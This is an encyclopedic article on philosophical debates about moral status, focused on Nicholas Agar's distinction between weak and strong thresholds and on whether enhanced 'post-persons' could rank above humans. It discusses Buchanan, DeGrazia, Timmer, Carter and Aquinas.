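# Weak and strong thresholds of moral status, and the creation of beings with a higher status than humans

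## What does it mean to have a higher moral status than a human?

A being's moral status is how much it counts morally in its own right, compared with other beings. Most people believe that humans have a higher moral status than other animals, and that all ordinary adult humans have equal status. Since 2009 a number of philosophers have asked whether genetic engineering, or machinery joined to the brain, might produce beings who stand above humans roughly as humans stand above sheep. The answer depends largely on how moral status is related to mental capacity. There may be a level of capacity beyond which no further gain affects status (a strong threshold). Or there may be a level beyond which moderate gains make no difference but much larger ones could (a weak threshold).

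### Counting at all and counting for more

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Allen Buchanan, whose *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009) distinguished two ideas that people often treat as one. A being has moral standing if it counts morally in its own right, to whatever degree. Moral status is comparative. If two beings both have standing but one counts for more, that one has the higher status. Not everyone uses the terms this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, for instance, uses "moral standing" as another name for moral status.

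A being counts morally in its own right if there are reasons to act for its sake. Scratching a parked car wrongs its owner, not the car, but kicking a dog wrongs the dog itself, regardless of who owns it or whether anyone else minds.

Suppose a building is on fire and a rescuer can save only one of the things inside. Nicholas Agar, in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?* (2013), observes that it would be a moral mistake to save a rock rather than a cat, or the cat rather than a person. The rock has no moral standing (Agar puts its moral status at zero). The cat and the person both have standing, but on the usual view the person has a higher status.

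The fire illustrates the idea of status, but it does not prove that the person's status is higher. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jeff McMahan and Peter Singer both hold, on different grounds, that death is very bad for an ordinary adult human and not very bad for most animals. If they are right, the person in the fire has more to lose, which could explain why the rescuer should choose the person even if the cat had the same status. Special relationships can mislead in a similar way. It may be worse for a father to kill his own child than a stranger's, even though the two children have equal status. So a claim about unequal status has to concern the difference that remains when the stakes are equal and personal ties play no part. An example is the claim that, when a cat and a person face the same pain for the same length of time, there is still more reason to spare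 the person.

On David DeGrazia's definition, a being has moral status if it has interests and moral agents have obligations regarding it that rest at least partly on those interests. Clarke and Savulescu (2021), in *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status*, report two defences of using the term as well as talking about interests and obligations. DeGrazia's is that it is a convenient shorthand. The other is that it links what we owe to a being with the non-moral facts about it, such as what its mind can do. The debate over enhancement relies on this link, because anyone who changes a mind changes some of those facts. Benjamin Sachs, however, thinks that talk of moral status can obscure the issues, and Oscar Horta thinks it can distort our view of how to treat particular individuals.

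### Status and virtue

"Morally superior" can describe a being who behaves better than others or a being to whom others owe more. Only the second meaning concerns moral status. A woman who gives a kidney to a stranger may be a better person than a neighbour who would never consider it, but murdering the neighbour would be just as grave a wrong as murdering her.

Agar distinguishes two kinds of enhancement. Moral disposition enhancement aims to increase the moral value of someone's actions or character. Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson have described how one might do this by boosting empathy and cooperativeness, and Thomas Douglas has proposed weakening certain emotions that interfere with acting well. Moral status enhancement gives a being a stronger entitlement to some kinds of beneficial treatment and makes it less eligible for some kinds of harm.

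Agar's example of a status enhancement is a sheep that engineers fit with cybernetic modifications, giving it mental powers identical to those of a human person. It should then qualify for the moral protections due to persons. Slaughtering it would be very much like murder, although most people would have seen nothing wrong with slaughtering it before the modifications. The sheep would keep its protections even if it turned out to be spiteful or lazy, as spiteful and lazy humans do.

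Russell Powell describes a similar change to a dog in *The biomedical enhancement of moral status*, an editorial published alongside Agar's article, and adds that virtually all parties to the debate agree it would raise the animal's status. They disagree about whether anyone could raise a human's status as the engineers raised the sheep's.

Moral status and virtue are connected in one way. On a broadly Kantian view, persons command respect because they can make moral judgments, so changing that capacity might in principle affect both how well someone behaves and how much others owe them. But this view bases respect on having the capacity, and people who use it badly still have it.

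### What "higher" can consist of

According to *On the Idea of Degrees of Moral Status* (Timmer, 2023), a being could have a higher moral status than a human in two ways, because status can vary along two dimensions. A being could rank higher than a human on one dimension without ranking higher on the other.

One dimension of moral status is the weight of the reasons to protect a being's rights and interests. A mouse and a child both have an interest in not being physically harmed, but if the child has the higher status, that interest may carry more weight in the child's case. This can work in several ways. The reasons to protect the higher-status being might always take precedence, which philosophers call lexical priority. They might instead count for more but sometimes be outweighed, so that a minor harm to an adult human could be justified if it prevented a major harm to a mouse. Or they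 might disable competing reasons altogether, so that, for example, the good of others can override a low-status being's interests but does not count at all against a high-status being's rights.

If humans had the lower status, strict lexical priority would let a trivial interest of the higher being override a human's interest in staying alive. Under the more modest priority, humans would lose some conflicts and win others, depending on the stakes. Timmer also points out that a theory can limit lexical priority to particular rights, such as the right not to be killed, and weigh everything else in the ordinary way.

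The other dimension is which rights and interests are protected at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two examples from lower down the scale. There might be a moral presumption against causing a chicken pain but none against killing it. A farmer has to feed the cows and the chickens but need not divide the feed fairly between them, whereas people distributing goods among other people do have to consider fairness. By analogy, a being above humans might have some protection that humans lack entirely, though it is much harder to say what that would be.

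According to Timmer, having more rights doesn't necessarily mean having a higher moral status. Perhaps only children have a right to unstructured time for play and only adults have a right to self-determination. Timmer is not sure that these examples are accurate, but if they are, children and adults have different sets of rights, and neither group necessarily has a higher status. A smaller set of rights may also merit more protection than a larger one. There may therefore be no single ranking of moral status. If one being has more protected interests and another has fewer but weightier ones, each is higher in one respect, and a theory that ranks them overall needs a way to combine these respects into one ranking.

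In the dispute about enhancement, "higher status" usually refers mainly to greater weight. McMahan, for example, measures a being's status chiefly by how large a benefit to others would have to be to justify sacrificing it.

### Persons, mere persons and post-persons

If humans have a higher moral status than sheep, something about humans must explain the difference. The usual explanation is personhood. A "person," in this technical sense, is a being with whatever capacities give typical adult humans their moral status.

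There are two common accounts of these capacities. On the Kantian account, which Buchanan favours, a person has practical rationality, which means they can act on reasons, answer to others for what they do, and hold others to account. On the Lockean account, a person is a rational, self-conscious being who is aware of having interests that persist over time. Agar mostly assumes the Kantian account but thinks his arguments apply to any view that makes a cognitive capacity essential to personhood. Other proposals include the capacity to care about things and the capacity to appreciate what is valuable, and there is no consensus on which account is right.

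Neither of the two main accounts makes membership of the human species a criterion for moral status. Clarke and Savulescu discuss McMahan's "superchimp", a chimpanzee that acquires, perhaps by gene editing, the cognitive capacities of a ten-year-old human. Intuitively, it should have the same moral status as a ten-year-old. Newborn babies, and some people with severe cognitive impairments, are human but lack the sophisticated capacities on either list. Most people nonetheless give them the same status as other humans. It has proved very difficult to explain why without also raising the status of a great many animals, and there is a large literature on the problem. Here, "higher than a human" means higher than a typical adult human.

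A mere person is a person who meets no criterion for any higher status, so if there are no higher statuses, every person is a mere person. A post-person is a being with a higher moral status than mere persons. Post-persons would still be persons, since they would have all the capacities that make someone a person, along with whatever gives them their higher status. A post-human, by contrast, is a human with radically enhanced abilities, such as telepathy or an IQ above 200. Post-humans are easy to describe, but it is disputed whether any of them would be post-persons.

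Buchanan doubts that a being could have a higher moral status than a human mainly because of his "moral equality assumption", which holds that everyone who has the characteristics sufficient for being a person has the same moral status. Part of the assumption's appeal is that people vary widely in how well they reason and how clearly they see their own lives, yet few would accept that those who reason better have a stronger right not to be killed. Clarke and Savulescu recall that slave-owning societies commonly took the enslaved to have a lower moral status than the free, and that Aristotle defended slavery by claiming that some people lacked the capacity for significant deliberation. Given this history, people are understandably reluctant to tie status to degrees of mental ability.

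But the assumption covers all possible persons, however far their minds might exceed ours, and not only the persons who now exist. Since a post-person would also be a person, Buchanan's wording rules out post-persons. Someone could be wholly committed to human equality and still regard equality among all possible persons as an open question.

### Why "full moral status" sounds like a ceiling

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines "full moral status" as the highest degree of moral status, so all who have it are equals. Philosophers often say that ordinary adult humans have full moral status, which makes the idea of a higher status sound confused. But the definition does not establish that humans are at the top, which needs its own argument. The same entry leaves room for doubt about this, since it allows that a view with thresholds is compatible with "more complex capacities" grounding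 higher degrees of status.

Timmer finds a related assumption throughout the literature, that if all beings within some range of capacity have equal status, that range must be the highest one. But even if all rivers have the same moral status, to take one of Timmer's examples, something else could still rank above them. In the same way, the equality of persons does not show that nothing ranks above persons. Clarke and Savulescu think it seems possible for some being to have a higher status than ordinary adult humans, and add that our difficulty in conceiving of such a being does not show that none could exist.

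### How the debate arose

Powell credits Buchanan with being the first to address the enhancement of moral status systematically. Buchanan's article appeared in *Philosophy and Public Affairs* in September 2009. McMahan's *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (2009) was published two months earlier, but McMahan had read Buchanan's drafts and was replying to them. He was writing about the moral status of human beings with radical cognitive limitations, and wanted to know what would follow for them, and for everyone else, if there were beings whose psychological capacities exceeded ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals. He called these beings "supra-persons" and found it plausible that they would have a higher status than we do, but conceded that his speculations "prove nothing".

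DeGrazia answered Buchanan in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in 2012. According to Wilson's *Persons, post-persons and thresholds* (2012), DeGrazia held that post-persons would be as justified in thinking themselves above persons as persons are in thinking themselves above animals, a view that presupposes the moral equality assumption is false. Wilson, Douglas, Buchanan and Agar all wrote commentaries in that issue. Buchanan was not persuaded, and Agar, in *Why we can't really say what post-persons are* (2012), objected to DeGrazia's attempt to describe what would set post-persons apart. DeGrazia replied to all four in *Genetic Enhancement, Post-persons, and Moral Status* (2012).

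Agar's own article went online later in 2012 and into print in the same journal in 2013. In it he drew the distinction between strong and weak thresholds, with the help of a taxonomy by Douglas. Agar defended two claims: that post-persons are possible, and that it would be wrong to risk creating them. His critics mostly disputed the second. Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, was sympathetic to the first claim but rejected the second, and Persson argued similarly in *Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'?* (2013). Sparrow (2012), in *The Perils of Post-Persons*, professed "genuine wonder" that philosophers had joined the scientists and futurists willing to contemplate their own obsolescence. David Wasserman challenged the first claim, questioning Agar's suggestion that we should defer to cognitively superior beings about who has which moral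 status. Agar had not changed his mind when he replied to his commentators in *Still afraid of needy post-persons* (2013).

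## What is the difference between a weak and a strong threshold?

Agar drew the distinction to answer the objection that it is hard to see how any moral status could be higher than personhood. Personhood looks like a threshold: a being either has enough practical rationality to be a person or it doesn't, and once it has enough, having more doesn't raise its status. Buchanan concluded that increasing someone's practical rationality would presumably produce "an enhanced person" rather than a being with a new and higher status. Agar calls this the problem of the logic of thresholds. He answers that "threshold" can mean two things, and only one of them rules out a status above personhood.

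### The two definitions

Agar defines a strong threshold as a point or region past which "no improvement to the capacities relevant to moral status makes any difference". He defines a weak threshold as one past which moderate improvements to those capacities make no difference, but "improvements of greater magnitude could make a difference to status".

Under either kind of threshold, someone just above it who learns to reason a little better keeps the same moral status. With a strong threshold, this holds for improvements of any size, while with a weak threshold it holds only for "moderate" ones.

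The phrase "point or region" allows for a threshold without a sharp boundary. There may be no exact level of practical rationality at which a being becomes a person, only a range in which it is unclear whether the being is one. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* notes that Buchanan accepts a "fuzzy lower boundary" of this kind. A fuzzy boundary doesn't affect Agar's distinction, which concerns what happens above the threshold.

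Agar does not quantify "moderate", but he suggests that it cover every difference within the observed human range above the minimum for personhood. The gap between someone who barely qualifies as a person and the most gifted reasoner who ever lived would then be moderate. This is a broad use of the word, but without it a weak threshold would not fit the belief that all human persons are equal.

A "moderate" improvement has to be measured from the threshold itself. Suppose instead that any gain of up to 20 points counted as moderate, wherever a being started. A being above the threshold could then gain 20 points repeatedly without a change in status, so no total gain would ever make a difference, and the weak threshold would have become a strong one. When improvement is measured from the threshold, a being already close to the top of the level stretch may need only a small further gain to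 reach a higher status.

### The shapes of the three views

Here, c is how much of the relevant capacity a being has, and S(c) is its moral status. Treating the capacity as a single number is a simplification. Practical rationality involves logical reasoning, abstraction and memory, among other things, and nobody has a scale that combines them. But the simplification makes the views easier to compare.

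- On the scalar view, S(c) rises whenever c rises. Agar's comparison is with wealth, since there is no point at which more money stops making someone wealthier.
- With a strong threshold at T, S(c) = S(T) for every c above T. The graph goes flat at T and never rises again.
- With a weak threshold at T, there is some higher level U such that S(c) = S(T) for every c between T and U. Above U, S(c) could be higher than S(T).

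Agar drew on a taxonomy by Douglas which, according to Timmer, distinguished "no threshold" (the scalar view), "threshold" and "plateau". Agar's strong threshold corresponds roughly to Douglas's "threshold", and his weak threshold to the "plateau", a level stretch that need not be the highest one. "Plateau" is arguably the better name, because a plateau is level throughout, whereas "weak" can suggest that the equality of the beings on it is insecure.

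Timmer describes all of these views in terms of a continuum, which is the whole scale of degrees to which a being can have the relevant property, and ranges, which are unbroken stretches of that scale. Status rises with the property in a scalar range and is the same for everyone in a non-scalar range. A threshold is a border between two ranges. The scalar view has a single scalar range that covers the whole continuum. Other views can combine ranges in any order. Timmer draws one with four ranges, in which status rises across the lowest, stays level across each of the next two, and rises again across the highest. Timmer knows of nobody who defends this view, but it is coherent.

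Agar's definitions do not restrict how moral status varies below a threshold. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* describes two possibilities raised in 2008. McMahan considered a view on which status rises by degrees between a lower level and the threshold of full moral status. DeGrazia raised the possibility that status rises consistently and then levels off where personhood begins. Both allow more than two levels of status, but both have a strong threshold at personhood if status stays level indefinitely after that point.

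A weak threshold also leaves open what happens above its plateau. Status might jump to a second plateau, or it might begin to rise continuously with every further gain. Agar expects a second plateau, and he treats post-personhood as another weak threshold.

### Five beings compared

Suppose the bar for personhood is at 10 and human persons range from 10 to 30. (The example leaves aside humans who would fall below 10, such as newborns.) On the weak view, there is also a second bar at 60. The table ranks five beings under each view. Within a column, beings with equal ranks have equal status, and a larger number means a higher status. The ranks show only order, so the gap between 1 and 2 may differ from the gap between 2 and 3.

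| Capacity | Scalar view | Strong threshold at 10 | Weak threshold at 10, second bar at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (an animal that is not a person) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 (a human who reasons poorly) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 28 (a human who reasons very well) | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 50 (a being beyond any human) | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 200 (a being far beyond any human) | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The scalar view gives each of the five a different status. It ranks the human at 28 above the human at 12, which few people would accept. Both threshold views make these humans equals and put the animal below them.

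The being at 50 is 20 points above the most able human, who is 20 points above someone who barely qualifies as a person. On both threshold views, it still has the same moral status as we do, so it is a post-human but not a post-person. The two views disagree only about the being at 200, which has the same status as other persons if there is a strong threshold at 10, but a higher status if there is a second threshold at 60.

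The second bar in a weak view doesn't have to be at 60. If it were at 40, the being at 50 would be a post-person too, and if it were at 500, even the being at 200 would be our equal. So there are many weak views, and some have almost the same consequences as a strong one. If the second bar were at a million, the weak and strong views would imply the same status for every being that anyone is ever likely to create.

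### Why human equality fits both

Agar thinks that a threshold view explains the observed equality of human persons well, and that this equality counts against the scalar view. But it can't help anyone choose between a strong threshold and a weak one, because it has been observed only between 10 and 30, where the two give identical answers. More observations from that range would not help, and neither would greater certainty that all humans are equals.

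The scalar view can fit the same observation only approximately. Timmer notes that the line relating capacity to status need not be straight. It could be almost level between 10 and 30 and much steeper above that, so that the differences in status among humans would be too small to affect how anyone should treat them. But the human at 28 would still have a very slightly higher status than the human at 12, and most people who believe in human equality mean that all humans have exactly the same status.

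One might also prefer the strong threshold because it is simpler, if both thresholds fit the data equally well. Agar concedes that the weak threshold is "not as theoretically tidy". How much this matters depends on why status is equal across the human range. The explanation may apply to any being above the threshold, in which case a being at 200 should have the same status as us. Or humans may be equals only because the differences between them are fairly small, and that explanation would not apply to a being at 200.

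Eric Schwitzgebel's *Superhuman Moral Standing* describes the same two options without using Agar's labels. We do not ordinarily think that people who feel more joy and suffering deserve more consideration than people with an even temper. Schwitzgebel finds it plausible that there is a "good enough" level, above which everyone is fully equal. Superhuman beings might then be our equals however far above that level they were, which would make it a strong threshold. Or they might have so much more of the relevant capacity that it amounted to "a genuine difference in kind", which would make the threshold weak.

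### Many weak thresholds, but only one strong one

Agar admits that weak thresholds may seem less intuitive than strong ones, but he thinks we use them all the time. His example is a language school that uses a placement test to sort Spanish students into introductory, intermediate and advanced classes. Some intermediate students barely avoided the introductory class, and others just missed the standard for the advanced one. These differences in ability don't affect which class they attend, although larger differences would.

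The school has set two bars on a single scale of ability. Agar argues that they must be weak thresholds, because placing one strong threshold on a scale rules out placing a second. Suppose there were strong thresholds of moral status at both 10 and 60. Because the one at 10 is strong, no gain beyond 10 would change a being's status, so there could be no threshold at 60. A scale can therefore hold any number of weak thresholds but at most one strong threshold, which has to come last.

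Agar's conclusion about the school goes slightly too far. His argument shows that the two bars cannot both be strong thresholds, but the upper one still could be. If the school has no class above the advanced one, a student who reads Cervantes for pleasure is in the same class as one who only just got in, and further study will not move either of them to a higher one. The bar for the advanced class is then a strong threshold. It would be a weak one if the school also ran a class for near-native speakers.

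The same is true of moral status. Suppose nothing changes above 60 on the weak view in the table. Then 10 is a weak threshold and 60 is a strong one. Someone can therefore believe both that there is a strong threshold somewhere and that post-persons are possible. Agar and Buchanan disagree about whether personhood is the ceiling of moral status, but they could still agree about whether there is a ceiling.

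The Spanish example shows that it makes sense for one scale to have several thresholds, but it isn't evidence that moral status has several. A school chooses its thresholds and can move them if classes get too big, whereas most philosophers in this debate think they are trying to discover where the thresholds of moral status are.

### Range properties

Philosophers often describe threshold views with a term from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls wanted to explain how people with unequal abilities could have an equal claim to justice. According to *Distributive justice, social cooperation, and the basis of equality* (Andersson 2022), his answer was that they are all "moral persons". A moral person has the capacity to form and pursue a view of what is worthwhile in life, and the capacity to understand principles of justice and act on them. Both capacities come in degrees, but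 anyone who has them to a certain minimum degree is a moral person, and nobody is more of one than anyone else. Rawls did not specify the minimum, but thought that "the overwhelming majority of mankind" would reach it.

Being a moral person is what Rawls called a range property. Everyone within a certain range has it equally, even though they differ in the capacities it depends on. Being old enough to vote is a simple example. A citizen of 70 is older than a citizen of 19 but no more eligible to vote.

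Calling personhood a range property does not make it a strong threshold, because a range can have other ranges above it, as Timmer's example of the rivers illustrated. In the United States, for instance, citizens can vote at 18 but can't serve in the House of Representatives until 25, in the Senate until 30, or as president until 35. Citizens aged 18 to 24 are equal in these rights, but they are not in the highest range.

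Rawls applied the idea only to distributive justice, which he understood as a matter of fair terms of cooperation, and it has drawn much criticism even there. According to Andersson, D. A. Lloyd Thomas objected that Rawls merely presupposed that differences above the minimum are irrelevant, and Richard Arneson objected that Rawls gave no plausible reason for this. Calling personhood a range property describes the equality of persons without explaining it. This is a problem for both weak and strong thresholds. In the numerical example, anyone who puts a weak threshold at 10 still has to explain why the humans at 12 and 28 are equals. Unlike defenders of a strong threshold, they also have to explain why differences in capacity start to matter again at 60.

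### What the labels leave out

"Strong" and "weak" describe how far a level stretch extends, and it is easy to read more into them than that.

Whether a threshold is weak or strong does not depend on how high it is. A strong threshold can be very low. Tom Regan, for example, held that all "subjects-of-a-life" have the same moral status, however much they differ above the minimum. These are beings with beliefs, desires, memory and a sense of the future, among other things, and Regan thought many animals qualify. If the threshold in the example were strong and set at 3 instead of 10, the animal at 5 would have the same moral status as all the others, including the being at 200. A strong threshold can also be so high that no human reaches it, like the one at 60.

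The labels also don't describe how much status rises at the threshold. Agar expects large gaps between one level and the next, while *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* defends thresholds that mark only moderate shifts. Either size is compatible with either kind of threshold. Even if personhood were only a weak threshold, persons could have a nearly absolute right not to be killed, and that right would be as strong for the human at 12 as for the human at 28.

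Showing that personhood might be a weak threshold does not show that a higher status exists. Agar writes that a weak threshold "permits but does not settle" the question of whether improving practical reason far beyond the human range would raise a being's status, and he argues separately that it would. The distinction does answer the objection he began with, because personhood can be a threshold without being the last one. Sparrow counts the distinction among the significant advances in Agar's article, but Gray (2020), in *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer*, observes that Agar says very little in support of weak thresholds. In Gray's view, Agar has given us enough reason to take higher statuses seriously but has not established that there are any.

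### More of the same capacity, or a new one

In the numerical example, the being at 200 has more of something that humans already have. A being might instead have a capacity that humans lack, and it is not obvious how Agar's definitions apply to this case.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a threshold view as one on which, if a feature is enough to give a being a certain status, that status does not change with how much of the feature the being has or how well the being displays it. A different feature might still raise the being's status. Suppose that extra practical rationality could never raise a being above persons, but that some capacity unlike any of ours would. Personhood would then be a strong threshold with respect to practical rationality, but not with respect to everything that could affect a being's status.

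Agar's definition refers to "the capacities relevant to moral status" in general, so the broader reading is the most natural. On this reading, gaining a new capacity that affects status counts as an improvement, and even that could not raise the status of a being above a strong threshold. Gray also reads the definition this way, taking strong thresholds to be insensitive both to changes in a being's capacities and to the addition of new ones. The broader reading also fits Buchanan's moral equality assumption, which covers all possible persons.

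On this reading, calling personhood a strong threshold means that a being could not have a higher status than ours by having more of what we have, or by having anything we lack. An argument that more practical rationality makes no difference would establish only the first half of this claim.

### What "could" means in the definition of a weak threshold

Agar's definition of a weak threshold uses the word "could", which has two possible readings. The choice between them makes a surprisingly big difference.

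We might take "weak threshold" as a claim about what is possible. Personhood is then a weak threshold if some improvement would give a being a higher status than persons have. On the graph, this means that S(c) is greater than S(T) at some level of capacity above U. A threshold is strong if there is no such level. So if status stays constant for some distance above a threshold, "weak" means "not strong". Anyone who calls personhood a weak threshold in this sense is already asserting that beings could have a higher status than persons, though not that any such being exists or that anyone knows how to make one.

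Or we might take "could" as a claim about what we know. Calling personhood a weak threshold then means that status is level across the moderate range and, for all we know, rises somewhere beyond it. Status might in fact never rise beyond that range, in which case personhood would be a strong threshold that we were not yet able to recognise. "Weak" and "strong" would no longer be rival accounts of how status depends on capacity, because "weak" would describe the limits of our knowledge and "strong" would describe moral status itself.

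Agar's usage does not settle which he means. In the Spanish class example, he writes that greater variation in ability "does" make a difference to a student's placement, which fits the first reading. When he turns to persons, he writes that a weak threshold leaves the question of higher statuses unsettled, which fits the second. Gray's paraphrase follows the first reading, saying that sufficiently altered beings "will" have some feature that makes a positive difference to their status. But if Agar had meant this, calling personhood a weak threshold would have assumed what he goes on to argue for in the rest of the first half of his article.

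The two readings also place the burden of proof differently. On the first, someone who calls personhood a weak threshold must argue that a higher status is possible. On the second, they need to show only that human persons are equals and that nothing we know rules out a higher status. Nearly everyone in the debate already accepts that human persons are equals, so the defender of a strong threshold must then explain why status should stay the same however far a being's capacities exceed our own.

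## Why might personhood be a strong threshold?

Buchanan argues that persons owe their status to being accountable for reasons, and that this status depends only on whether a being has that capacity. Others could still reason with a being who reasoned far better than any human, as they can with us.

### The argument from accountability

Buchanan starts from what DeGrazia calls the Respect Model, on which sentient animals have some moral status and persons have a higher one that they share equally. The model descends from Kant. As *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* quotes him, Buchanan bases the status of persons on the "capacity to engage in mutual accountability through the giving and heeding of reasons". His argument against post-persons then goes like this:

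1. A being has the high status we associate with persons if, and only if, it can be accountable for reasons.
2. Leaving aside some borderline cases, a being either has this capacity or lacks it.
3. Having the capacity makes a great difference to how others may treat the being.
4. Having more of it, however much more, makes no further difference of comparable importance.
5. So improving the capacity in someone who already has it produces an enhanced person, with the same status as before.

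In support of the third step, Buchanan points out that we may not manipulate a being who can respond to reasons as if it were an object. We have to reason with it, and we may coerce it only under conditions that take account of its ability to respond to reasons. We may also hold it responsible for what it does, and sometimes we must. A vet can hold a cat down to give it an injection, and nobody can reasonably blame the cat if it bites. A doctor has to tell an adult patient what the injection is for, ordinarily has to accept a refusal, and can reasonably blame the patient for biting.

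Now suppose the patient reasons vastly better than the doctor and spots a side effect the doctor had overlooked. The doctor would be wise to listen, but still owes the patient an explanation and still has to accept a refusal. Buchanan could not see how having more of the capacity, however much more, could change what we owe a being in the way that acquiring it does.

DeGrazia had described beings who are far more impartial than humans and hardly ever suffer from weakness of will. Buchanan thought they would be more admirable than us but would not have a higher status. He also thought DeGrazia faced a dilemma. If any increase in accountability raises status, there are indefinitely many statuses, and humans who reason well outrank humans who reason badly. If only a very large increase raises status, there must be a second threshold, and DeGrazia had no account of where it was. Buchanan thought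 we can judge more reliably whether a being can respond to reasons than whether it does so well enough to outrank everyone else who can.

### Why equality seems to need a cut-off

Anyone who believes that humans are equals needs to justify ignoring differences in how well humans reason. Buchanan's justification is that we owe respect to anyone who has the capacity to reason, however much of it they have. Neiders (2015), in *Can There Be Post-Persons*, compares personhood on this view to a driving licence. Everyone with a licence has the same right to drive, however well they drive.

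Neiders reports that Buchanan, in a 2011 book, saw the respect-based view's ability to explain the equality of persons as an advantage. He contrasted it with interest-based views of status, which seemed to him "a kind of debunking of the idea of different moral statuses". On the respect-based view, persons rank above animals, as is commonly believed, and the capacity that gives them this higher status also makes them equal to each other.

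If this explanation is right, it also applies to beings above the human range. A defender of a weak threshold needs an explanation that doesn't apply to them, and the obvious candidate is that the differences among humans are too small to matter.

But this would make equality depend on how widely humans happen to vary. Suppose psychologists discovered that the gap between the best and worst human reasoners was ten times larger than anyone had thought. Few people who believe in equality would conclude that the best reasoners might have a stronger right to life. Their belief in equality seems never to have depended on the gap being small, and this is some evidence for a strong threshold. Agar could reply that "moderate" differences include the whole human range, however wide it is, but then the smallness of the differences would no longer explain why humans are equals.

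Buchanan, like Rawls, faces the objection that it is arbitrary to ignore differences above the threshold. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* calls this the variations objection. If differences in capacity affect status below the threshold, between mice and dolphins, for example, why should they have no effect above it? Buchanan can answer this if the second step of his argument is true. Mice and dolphins would then have none of the capacity that makes persons equal, and any difference in their status would come from something else, such as how richly they feel. No single capacity would matter by degree below the threshold but not above it. This answer fails if some animals have a little of the capacity that makes persons equal.

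### Respect as declining to look

The political philosopher Ian Carter gives a different reason for ignoring these differences. In *Respect and the Basis of Equality* (2011), he argues that respecting persons means treating them as "opaque", paying attention only to their outward features as agents. Once we know that someone has the minimum capacities of an agent, we decline to measure how far above the minimum they are. On Carter's view, a government that tested its citizens' powers of deliberation and gave extra votes to those who did well would fail to respect its citizens, even if the tests were accurate.

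This reason includes no upper limit. In the numerical example, where humans range from 10 to 30, a being at 200 would also be an agent. Giving it a higher status than ours would require measuring its capacities and comparing them with ours, which would seem incompatible with respect for both parties.

Carter's reason favours having only one threshold, even though Carter has to allow one measurement to check that a being meets the minimum. When we make that check, we don't yet know that the being is a person, so we don't yet know that we owe it this kind of respect. If we added a second check at 60, and ignored only the differences between 10 and 60, we would be measuring someone we already knew to be a person.

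It is less clear that this makes personhood a strong threshold in Agar's sense, because a duty to ignore differences in people's capacities doesn't imply that those differences have no effect on status. In *Basic Equality Revisited* (2021), Carter accepts that people's underlying capacities differ, and holds that we have moral reasons to attend only to the range property of being above the minimum. He can move from these reasons to equal status because he thinks that societies construct moral and political status, and ought to construct it on the range property. But Buchanan and Agar treat status as something to discover. If they are right, a being at 200 might have a higher status that respect required everyone to overlook.

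If societies do construct status, they might have reason to construct it differently once some of their members were at 200. Carter's argument would give them a reason not to, but they would have to weigh it against any reasons for recognising the difference.

It also matters who has the duty not to look. In *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy* (2019), Carter distinguishes a "state only" version, in which the duty applies only to relations between the state and its citizens, from a "twofold" version, in which individuals must also treat each other's basic capacities for agency as opaque and the state must ignore certain other capacities too. If only the state has the duty, a government could not rank enhanced citizens above the rest, but this would not settle whether a passer-by at a fire should rescue the enhanced person first. The twofold version would therefore be more useful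 to a defender of the strong threshold.

### Dignity that does not come in degrees

Some religious thinkers base dignity on the kind of being someone is, regardless of how well that being functions. *The ontological and moral significance of persons* (Eberl 2017) defends such a view, derived from the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas. Following the sixth-century philosopher Boethius, Aquinas defined a person as "an individual substance of a rational nature". He thought persons have a special dignity because they have "dominion over their acts", whereas other animals act from natural necessity.

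On this view, someone can have a rational nature without being able to exercise it. Eberl counts human embryos and people in a persistent vegetative state as persons, although neither can give or heed reasons. The dignity of a person also isn't earned by behaving well, and Eberl notes that, in the Christian tradition, Hitler was as much a person as the prisoners at Auschwitz.

Eberl agrees with Buchanan that personhood is all or nothing. A being either has the inherent capacity for autonomy or doesn't, even though outside pressures can limit people's autonomy to different degrees. He says the same of self-consciousness, because a being either can have first-person thoughts or can't. He illustrates such thoughts with an example from the philosopher Lynne Baker. Oedipus was horrified that he himself had killed his father and married his mother, not simply that someone had killed his own father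 and married his own mother.

Other accounts give a larger role to the human species. Patrick Lee and Robert George, whom Eberl quotes, hold that being human is sufficient for full moral worth but is not the criterion for it, so we would owe the same respect to an extraterrestrial with a rational nature. Eva Kittay compares membership of the species to membership of a family. On her view, a human who reasons badly is no less one of us, just as a child who does badly at school is no less a member of the family. This may explain why humans are equals, but it doesn't explain why nothing could rank above them, because belonging to a family doesn't determine how its members rank against outsiders.

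Aquinas believed in angels, whom he considered persons superior to humans. According to Eberl, he held that angels have free will "in a higher degree of perfection" than humans do, and that their dignity surpasses ours. But he did not claim that their interests therefore override ours. Eberl concludes that even if dignity comes in degrees, nobody may violate the basic interests of the lowliest person, such as staying alive, to promote those of more dignified persons.

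On Aquinas's view, personhood is only partly a strong threshold. If a being's dignity is its moral status, then angels, who have more dignity than humans, are post-persons, and the threshold is weak. But a person with more dignity could not claim priority over us, so our basic interests are protected as they would be under a strong threshold. Aquinas also held that the less perfect exists for the sake of the more perfect. Eberl admits that this might seem to justify post-persons in using us as we use animals, and only the threshold at personhood prevents it.

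Eberl doubts that enhancement could raise anyone's dignity in this way. Angels owe their greater freedom to being immaterial, and an enhanced human would still be material. A follower of Aquinas would add that no individual can survive a change in its essential nature, so if engineers gave a person a higher nature, they would have replaced that person with someone else. These arguments depend on Aquinas's metaphysics, and someone who rejects it will need another reason to think that humans could not become post-persons.

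### Is accountability all or nothing?

DeGrazia disputes the second step of Buchanan's argument. We can expect a well-trained dog to come when called and not to bite family friends, and a small child not to hit other children. DeGrazia concludes that both are slightly accountable for what they do. Wherever we draw the line for moral agency, some beings below it will still be slightly accountable.

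DeGrazia argues that a large enough difference in degree amounts to a difference in kind. If he is right, dogs rank below us because they have much less capacity for moral accountability, not because they have none. Post-persons could reason about us in the same way, since we are haphazard moral agents, easily swayed by bias and distraction, and they might be reliable ones. Our accountability could look as slight to them as a dog's does to us.

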